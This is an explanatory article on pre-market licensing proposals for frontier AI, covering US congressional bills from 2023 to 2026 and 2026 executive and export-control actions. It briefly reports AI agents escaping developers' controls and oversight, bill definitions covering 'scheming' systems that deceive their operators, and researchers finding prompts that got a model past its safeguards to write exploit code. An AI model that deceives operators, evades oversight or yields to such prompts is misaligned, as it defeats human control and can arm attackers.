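# Pre-market licensing for frontier AI and its precedents in drug approval and reactor licensing

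## What a pre-market license is

A pre-market license is permission that a company must get from a public authority before it can lawfully release a product. Many writers call it approval. It is different from a software license, which sets the terms on which a developer lets others copy its model. In the United States, a drug maker needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine, and a power company needs it from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it can run a reactor. Since 2023, members of Congress, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed a similar rule for the most capable AI models. Congress has not passed one. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the sponsors of three AI safety bills were still pressing for action in mid-September 2026. None of the bills would create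 a license in the strict sense.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the narrower term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the regulator can both require tests and refuse release based on the results. Either power can exist alone. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results but gave officials no veto. A city that issues a fixed number of taxi permits controls entry without requiring tests. The two powers are stronger together. A company will run its tests the way the regulator prescribes, because other tests will not get its product approved. It will also test more than it otherwise would, since the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company needs to satisfy itself.

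AI licensing is usually compared to drug approval because the FDA decides on the basis of experiments that the maker must run before the first sale. It is also compared to reactor licensing because a rare accident could harm many people who never agreed to the risk, so the operator must make the case for the plant's safety in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds aircraft as a third model, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing AI, takes most of its procedure from aviation.

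### Which models count as frontier models

A frontier model is, loosely, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that no single definition has won agreement. Some definitions look only at capability relative to the best existing models, while others also require that the model be potentially dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counts only highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It uses "could" because many of the precautions it proposes come before anyone knows what a model can do. It also concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a statute.

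Legislators have mostly set the threshold by the number of operations used in training instead. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both set it at more than 10^26 operations, which 100,000 processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would complete in about 12 days. California's statute uses the same figure. The FRONTIER Act and, in the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, California's statute also count the operations a developer later uses for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in later training therefore exceeds the threshold, though neither stage does so alone.

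Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to capability. Anderljung and colleagues point out that better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model. Under the House bill, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold. The Senate bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

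Dollar thresholds then separate large developers from small ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million in gross revenue over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. An earlier draft from the same group of legislators, the Great American AI Act, used a single threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a university that crossed the computing threshold on borrowed machines would have to publish a report on its model, but it would not need the annual audit if it had spent less than $1 billion on AI development.

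### Burden, standard and default

Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model on March 1 and that same day files everything the law requires. The agency is short of staff, and by September 1 nobody there has opened the file.

If the law requires a license and has no provision for delay, the developer may not release the model during those six months, however safe it is. A federal court can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but it normally requires the agency to make a decision without dictating what that decision must be. The default outcome is what happens to the product when the regulator does nothing, and here it is "no release".

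A license can also take effect automatically unless the regulator denies it. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and if the agency didn't act, the application took effect. Congress changed this default for drugs in 1962. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could release its model 60 days after applying, even if no official had read the application.

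The burden of proof is a separate matter. Whoever bears it must supply convincing evidence, and loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. Suppose the agency reviews the file and finds that the tests of whether the model helps novices culture a pathogen are ambiguous, because some novices did better with it but the groups were too small to tell. Under a license the developer bears the burden, so the agency refuses. The FRONTIER Act would put the burden on the government. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, effective as soon as the developer was served with the order. The developer could then apply for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to demonstrate that adequate evidence supports the order. On the same ambiguous tests the Secretary might well lose, and the model would return to the market after a few weeks.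 The burden and the default can also favor different sides, as they did under the 1938 drug law, which required the manufacturer to submit evidence of safety but let it sell the drug if the agency did not act.

Licenses also differ in how much proof they require, which lawyers call the standard. An ordinary civil plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. American drug law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug does what its label claims, which means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. A reactor applicant has to show "adequate protection" of the public, a phrase that leaves far more to the regulator's judgment. If the standard is low enough, the license becomes a formality. The U.S. Senate bill comes close to this. It would forbid a developer to deploy a model without taking part in a federal testing program, but it would not require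 any particular test result. The bill also sets no deadline and provides for no approval decision, so a developer that had handed over everything officials requested could argue that it was free to release its model.

### The alternatives to a license

Most AI rules now in force or before Congress do not require a license. Registration puts a developer or a model on an official list. Notice before release gives the agency some weeks' warning, which helps only if the agency has another power to use in that time. Mandatory disclosure, the form legislators have favored so far, requires the developer to publish what it knows about a model's risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds state bills and foreign rules converging on published safety frameworks. Under a federal draft described in the Future of Privacy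 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the developer would publish its report before or at launch, and no official would have to read it first.

The European Union requires technical documentation and summaries of training data for general-purpose models, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes. Some developers must also explain why they are going ahead with deployment, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). In China, companies whose public generative AI services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state.

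A third-party audit brings in an outside examiner, often to check whether the developer has followed its own safety plan. Conformity assessment is easier to confuse with a license because it also happens before release. An assessor checks the product against published standards and certifies that it conforms, but the assessor need not be a public authority. The EU's original 2021 proposal for high-risk AI systems let some providers do the check themselves, and *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) urged stronger safeguards for those internal checks. Liability does not block release, but it makes the developer pay damages if an injured person can prove the case in court. An emergency order stops a model that the government has found dangerous.

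The table applies each regime in its plain form to the developer that filed on March 1. The 60-day and 30-day periods are illustrations.

| Regime | What the developer must do before release | Who has to prove something | What may lawfully happen by September 1 if the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| License, no automatic approval | Obtain approval | Developer | No release |
| License, automatic approval after 60 days | Apply and wait | Developer | Release from April 30 |
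| Registration | File its details | Nobody | Release from March 1 |
| Notice, 30 days ahead | Send notice and wait | Nobody | Release from March 31 |
| Mandatory disclosure | Publish a report | Nobody, though the report must be truthful | Release on publication |
| Third-party audit | Hire an auditor, often on a yearly cycle | Developer, to the auditor | Release from March 1, unless the law makes a passed audit a condition |
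| Conformity assessment | Complete the check against standards | Developer, to itself or a certifying body | Release once the check is complete |
| Liability | Nothing | Injured person, after the harm | Release from March 1 |
| Emergency order | Nothing | Government | Release from March 1 |

An understaffed agency stops the release in one of the nine rows. In the others, the developer waits a fixed period or not at all, and any danger in the model reaches the public without the government having examined it. Legislators can also combine these forms. Carpenter and Ezell stress that approval usually operates alongside other controls. Drug makers, for example, need approval, but they also report side effects afterwards and face lawsuits.

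Companies sometimes wait for government approval even when no statute requires it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI limited the 2026 launch of its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that the administration then cleared a broad release. Such de facto approval can delay a model as effectively as a license requirement, but no law sets the standard or the deadline.

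### Models, firms, facilities and training runs

A license also has to define what it covers. The most familiar kind covers a product, so each new model would need its own application. This works for drugs because a molecule stays the same from the laboratory to the pharmacy, but an AI model can keep changing. Carpenter and Ezell note that fine-tuning can alter a model's abilities, as can the software a customer builds around it, and that it is hard to say when the result becomes a new product. If the developer in the example improves its model in July, while its March application is pending, somebody has to decide whether the application still covers the model.

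Licensing the firm avoids that difficulty. In the European Union, for example, a bank needs a license to operate, and its supervisor can revoke it. A developer that already held such a license could release its new model on March 1 even if the agency were short of staff. But nobody would have to examine the model itself. An agency worried about the model would have to act against the firm, and would probably have to justify doing so.

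A facility license for AI would cover a large datacenter, as a reactor license covers a plant. The main argument for it is that it would help prevent theft. A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it before release gets everything the developer paid for. Inspecting the datacenter can make theft harder, but an inspector learns little there about how the model will behave once millions of people use it.

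Finally, a license can cover an activity, above all a training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how a government might introduce such a license in stages. Developers would first give notice of large runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as they would for a rocket launch. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer would need authorization before training, based on the model's details, a timetable, agreed security measures and an estimate of how the model's abilities will grow. During the run, the regulator and developer would agree on the conditions for release and on an experiment to test each one. An agency's failure to respond does harm earlier in such a system, because the chips stand idle during the six months. The evidence also differs, because there is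 no model to test before training and the developer can offer only forecasts and promises about security.

The argument for requiring a license that early is that a release license doesn't cover a model's use inside the company. The U.S. Senate bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, and most proposals for release licenses take a similar approach. The developer in the example could therefore use its unapproved model internally from March 1 to write code or help build the next model. Anderljung and colleagues give this reason for licensing development as well as release, noting that companies use models internally before any launch and may never intend to launch some of them. They cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and the federal program that registers laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens.

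## Licensing bills in Congress, 2023 to 2026

Between May 2023 and December 2026, members of Congress and one advocacy group proposed at least seven plans that would make the release of an advanced AI model depend on federal permission or testing. None has become law. Some would let officials block a model's release, while others would only let them examine the model first.

| Date | Proposal | AI covered | Regulator | What release would depend on | Fate |
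|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Sophisticated general-purpose models, and models for high-risk uses | New independent body | A license | Never became a licensing bill |
| April 2024 | Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or meant for hazardous fields | Left open | A license | Became a bill, which expired in January 2025 |
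| April 2024 | Center for AI Policy's model bill | "High-concern" systems | New agency | A permit | Found no sponsor |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Systems above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Taking part in federal testing | In committee |
| September 2026 | Sanders-Casar bill | Systems at or above 10^25 operations | New cabinet department | A company charter and approval of the system | No vote |
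| September 2026 | Warner-Schatz-Kim bill | New frontier models | New board in the Commerce Department | Giving the board access 45 days ahead | Blocked by one senator's objection |
| December 2026 | Schiff's MONITOR Act | Advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval | Just introduced |

### The 2023 hearing and framework

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules Congress should adopt. Altman's first choice was a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also asked for audits by outside experts and for safety standards based on tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself out of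 its developer's control. He thought more powerful future models would need licenses, but the models of 2023 did not. He preferred to identify those future models by their capabilities, although he granted that computing power would be easier to measure.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a company offered a model to a hundred million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Altman himself later opposed mandatory approval before release.

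That September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license. To qualify, they would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit any company that applied. The framework also called for letting injured people sue AI companies.

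These conditions concern how well a company is run more than whether its model is safe. Unless the oversight body wrote a stricter rule, a developer could have met them by showing that it tests its models, regardless of the results. The framework set no deadline for the body to decide and gave applicants no way to appeal, so an unlicensed developer would have had to wait if the body did not act. A developer that already held a license might have been able to release its next model without asking again. The two senators never turned the licensing plan into a bill.

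### The narrower plans of 2024

In April 2024 Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a license that addressed far fewer dangers. Reed's office wrote in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that they wanted to stop foreign adversaries and other bad actors from using advanced AI to cause widespread harm. Their framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for fields such as bioengineering and nuclear development. A developer would notify the government before starting a large training run and submit the model for evaluation before release. Officials would consider only whether its safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse were sufficient.

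The license came in tiers. A developer could publish a low-risk model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, for anyone to download. It could offer a riskier model only to vetted customers or for limited public use. Tiers give an agency an option between full approval and refusal when the evidence is ambiguous. If the pathogen tests in the earlier example left officials unsure, they could license the model for a few hundred known customers and wait for better data.

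The four senators left open which agency should do this work. They and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, later turned the framework into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to Hassan's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. They introduced it in December 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended in January, the same time Romney retired from the Senate.

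In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill that no member of Congress introduced. It would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to sort AI systems into tiers of concern and require permits for those in the upper tiers, including a permit to train them. Makers of specialized tools, such as fraud detectors and self-driving cars, could have used a fast-track form to avoid most of the process. The agency would also have had emergency powers to halt dangerous work.

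### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would require less of developers than their earlier framework. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which already runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Hawley said the program would leave Congress and the public better informed about the risks of AI, according to his office's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

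The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up the program, which would cover any system above the 10^26 threshold. The Senate bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commerce, or who takes steps to start a training run. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model could therefore fall under the bill. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it.

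S. 2938 would require each developer to participate in the program and provide the materials the Secretary requests, which may include the code, the training data, the weights and details of the model's design. The government would do the testing and draw the conclusions, whereas a drug maker has to assemble the case that its product works.

Officials would use these materials to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labor markets. Testers with the skills of sophisticated attackers would try to get around the system's safeguards. Some of the work would be classified, and outside assessors would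 take part where feasible. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks and the safety measures.

Accounts of the bill differ on how much regulatory oversight it creates. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, said it would force developers to submit models for testing before they can reach the market. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, on a bill-tracking site, calls it a "mandatory federal review system". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concluded that the bill gives the department no power of regulatory oversight, but predicted that compulsory disclosure and fines would make it a regulatory scheme in practice and that active regulation would follow.

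Under the bill's text, a developer may release a model that fails every test. The ban on deployment applies only to developers that have not met the two duties, and neither duty depends on the test results. Officials may develop containment protocols and other safeguards in response to what they find, but these are recommendations.

The bill never defines "participate", so it is unclear how long a cooperative developer would have to wait. Suppose the developer that finished its model on March 1 enrolls that day and delivers everything the department requests. If participation means enrolling and answering requests, it may release the model on March 1. If participation means staying until the testers have finished, an understaffed department could delay the release for months without making a decision. The first reading fits the text better, since the bill tells the department to "offer" testing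 and sets no point at which testing ends. But a developer that relied on it would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. Over the 184 days from March 1 to September 1, that comes to at least $184 million.

The fine also applies to a developer that refuses to participate and never releases anything. The bill has no appeal procedure, so a developer that disputed an official's view of its duties would have to rely on general administrative law or contest the fine in court. The bill also does not delay the ban on deployment, even though the department has 90 days to create the program in which developers must participate.

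Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a license in 2023, but their S. 2938 would instead have the government collect data for designing one. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements", and would have to update it every year. The Secretary would also develop options, potentially including nationalization, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

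If Congress later built a licensing requirement on this bill, it would have to rewrite the definitions. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes a chatbot writing 300 words when asked for 200. A definition that broad clutters the statistics while the tests carry no consequences, but it would keep nearly every model off the market if release depended on the results.

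The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day of introduction, and LegisLetter listed no later action as of mid-2026. The program could also pass as part of a much larger bill on AI and children's online safety from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. An outline from her office lists the same Energy Department program and the same duty to participate. Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in mid-September 2026 to hold a vote on their bill, after AI companies disclosed over the summer that their agents had escaped their controls. In a September 29 op-ed in *The Washington Post*, Hawley cited national security in calling for mandatory testing before deployment.

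### The Sanders-Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the most sweeping plan on September 23, 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would regulate three kinds of AI work in three stages: a permanent prohibition, a pause and then a license.

The prohibition covers artificial superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that someone could easily modify to meet the first criterion also counts. S. 2938 also defines superintelligence, but it requires human-level performance combined with long-term autonomy and a potential to alter itself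 in ways that escape human control. Under the Sanders-Casar definition, human-level performance across many tasks is enough, so a developer of a general-purpose model that already equals people at many kinds of office work could not be sure that its product was legal.

The pause applies to advanced systems below that level. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that it covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The 100,000 processors that would take 12 days to reach the S. 2938 threshold would reach this one in about 28 hours. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It has no end date, so if a later Congress declined to fund the department, even the training of new models covered by the pause would remain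 prohibited.

After the pause, the bill would license companies and require separate approval for each advanced system. Stan reported that a company could not develop or sell such systems until the department had granted it a charter, which amounts to a license for the firm. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes rules under which firms would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reported that advanced systems would need federal approval. A company with a valid charter could therefore still be unable to release its model.

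The sponsors left most of the evidence question to the department, which would write the rules with advice from a board of experts. They were more specific about some abilities that alarm them, which Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Accounts differ on the legal effect of these characteristics. Roll Call reported that Casar described a ban on systems that display them, while Stan wrote that the bill's section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. Under the sponsors' short summary, the department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a developer could sometimes repair a model instead of abandoning it.

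Individuals who violated the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The summary compares these to the existing punishments for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It mentions no appeal against a refusal.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the plan on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It cited promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their technology outran their ability to control it, and Sanders argued that none had taken meaningful steps to honor them. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems. Some other advocates of regulation withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors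 for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged an objection from some in the industry that the United States should not pause alone. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements on superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

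### Warner's bills and the Senate talks

The earlier Secure AI Act from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was more modest. It would have required developers to give the government access to frontier models, which it defined by capability instead of computing power. The National Security Agency would have tested the models and shared guidance that developers would not have had to follow. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, called this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The bill went a step further than President Trump's executive order on frontier models, which made early access voluntary.

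Warner's next bill, which he wrote with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, added binding rules for developers. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would need to have safety plans, give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

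The 45 days work as a notice period. If the developer in the example gave the board access on March 1 and heard nothing, it could release the model on April 15, provided the model met the board's standards. Roll Call reports no requirement that the board approve the model first. The board's power would depend on how strict its standards were and on the penalties for violating them. A strict standard that a developer had to meet before release could work much like a license, though the board would still have to notice a violation and act on it.

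On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips committee work and a roll-call vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the outcome is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Schatz had argued that companies heading for enormous stock offerings could not be expected to regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal rules to address the "patchwork" of state AI laws.

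Many of the groups lobbying for strict rules wanted something close to Warner's bill. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, had sent Senate leaders a letter asking for, at a minimum, binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They did not ask for a license. They went further than most of the bills by asking for closer examination of models before companies deploy them internally as well as externally, citing incidents in which models had escaped human oversight.

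Cruz was meanwhile negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Semafor described their bill as the only one with a chance before 2027, and Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and create a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which the coalition's letter had urged senators not to do. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

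### After the November 2026 elections

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made AI legislation more likely, though not necessarily a licensing requirement. Sanders said afterwards, in an interview quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. The same article cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, a question so broad that a person could answer yes while preferring published safety reports to an approval agency. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told the magazine that she saw bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports. By December 4, Democrats were turning to preventing AI's worst harms, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set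 their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, revived licensing that week with the MONITOR Act, under which a developer would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it a "full-on licensing regime" and add that it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Its license is more conventional than the one in the Sanders-Casar plan because developers would not have to wait out a general pause. House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts revised the FRONTIER Act, under which the government must justify a block.

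Hashim and colleagues count these as the three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the Senate draft of September, none would override stronger state laws. The disagreement has therefore narrowed to whether a developer must wait for approval or may release its model unless officials block it.

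None of the three bills has much time left in the present Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. Any that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. A licensing bill would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, as well as the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Roll Call reported that Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when reporters asked him on September 29 why the heads of AI companies should be trusted to regulate themselves.

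## Federal control of model releases in 2026 without a licensing law

Congress had passed none of these bills by the spring of 2026, when federal officials began to influence how companies released their most capable models. They were responding to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The model could find and potentially exploit software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to a select group of companies, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

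Kahn (2026) wrote in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House then reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Officials did not scrutinize OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same way, although OpenAI and the British government found in tests that it was almost as capable, and OpenAI was offering it to a wider group of partners.

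On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) that officials were studying an order under which models that create vulnerabilities would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug." Taken literally, such an order would have put the burden of proof on the developer, which a president cannot do without authority from Congress. Kahn reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media and said the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

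The administration instead drafted an order for voluntary vetting, under which developers could give agencies up to 90 days with a model before its release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after a call from David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary vetting could become a de facto licensing regime and slow American companies in their race with China.

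### The order of June 2

Trump signed a revised version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies. It can bind a private company only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power, and this one placed no binding requirements on companies.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary program for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may ask officials whether its model qualifies, give them access for up to 30 days, and help them choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

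Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). But the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long the model may stay with those partners before its public release. If the developer in the earlier example gave officials its model on March 1, it could share the model with selected partners on March 31, and officials could still be asking it in September to delay the public launch.

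Sacks also wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime. The clause he had in mind provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore require a license under an older statute without violating the order, and it did so ten days later.

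Critics also thought the order was too weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or officials defined covered models too narrowly.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

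On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required an export license for any use of either model by a foreign national, including foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

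Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that particular exports need a license. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Unlike the June 2 order, these letters have legal force under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a company that ignores one risks fines and prosecution.

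This letter went well beyond the department's earlier practice. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked this power. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country.

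The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could do the same. If so, withdrawing Fable deprived attackers of very little, because they could get the same help from other models.

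Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government disputes that it acted on a tip alone. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks," S&P Global (2026) reported. He said another part of the department had made the assessment. He also acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter, although they normally review export license applications. Without seeing the assessment, outsiders cannot tell how strong the case against Fable was.

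Anthropic regained permission in stages. On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5, and extended access to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

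The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating to give Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign partners. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The agreement gave the department some influence over Anthropic's future models.

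### The GPT-5.6 preview

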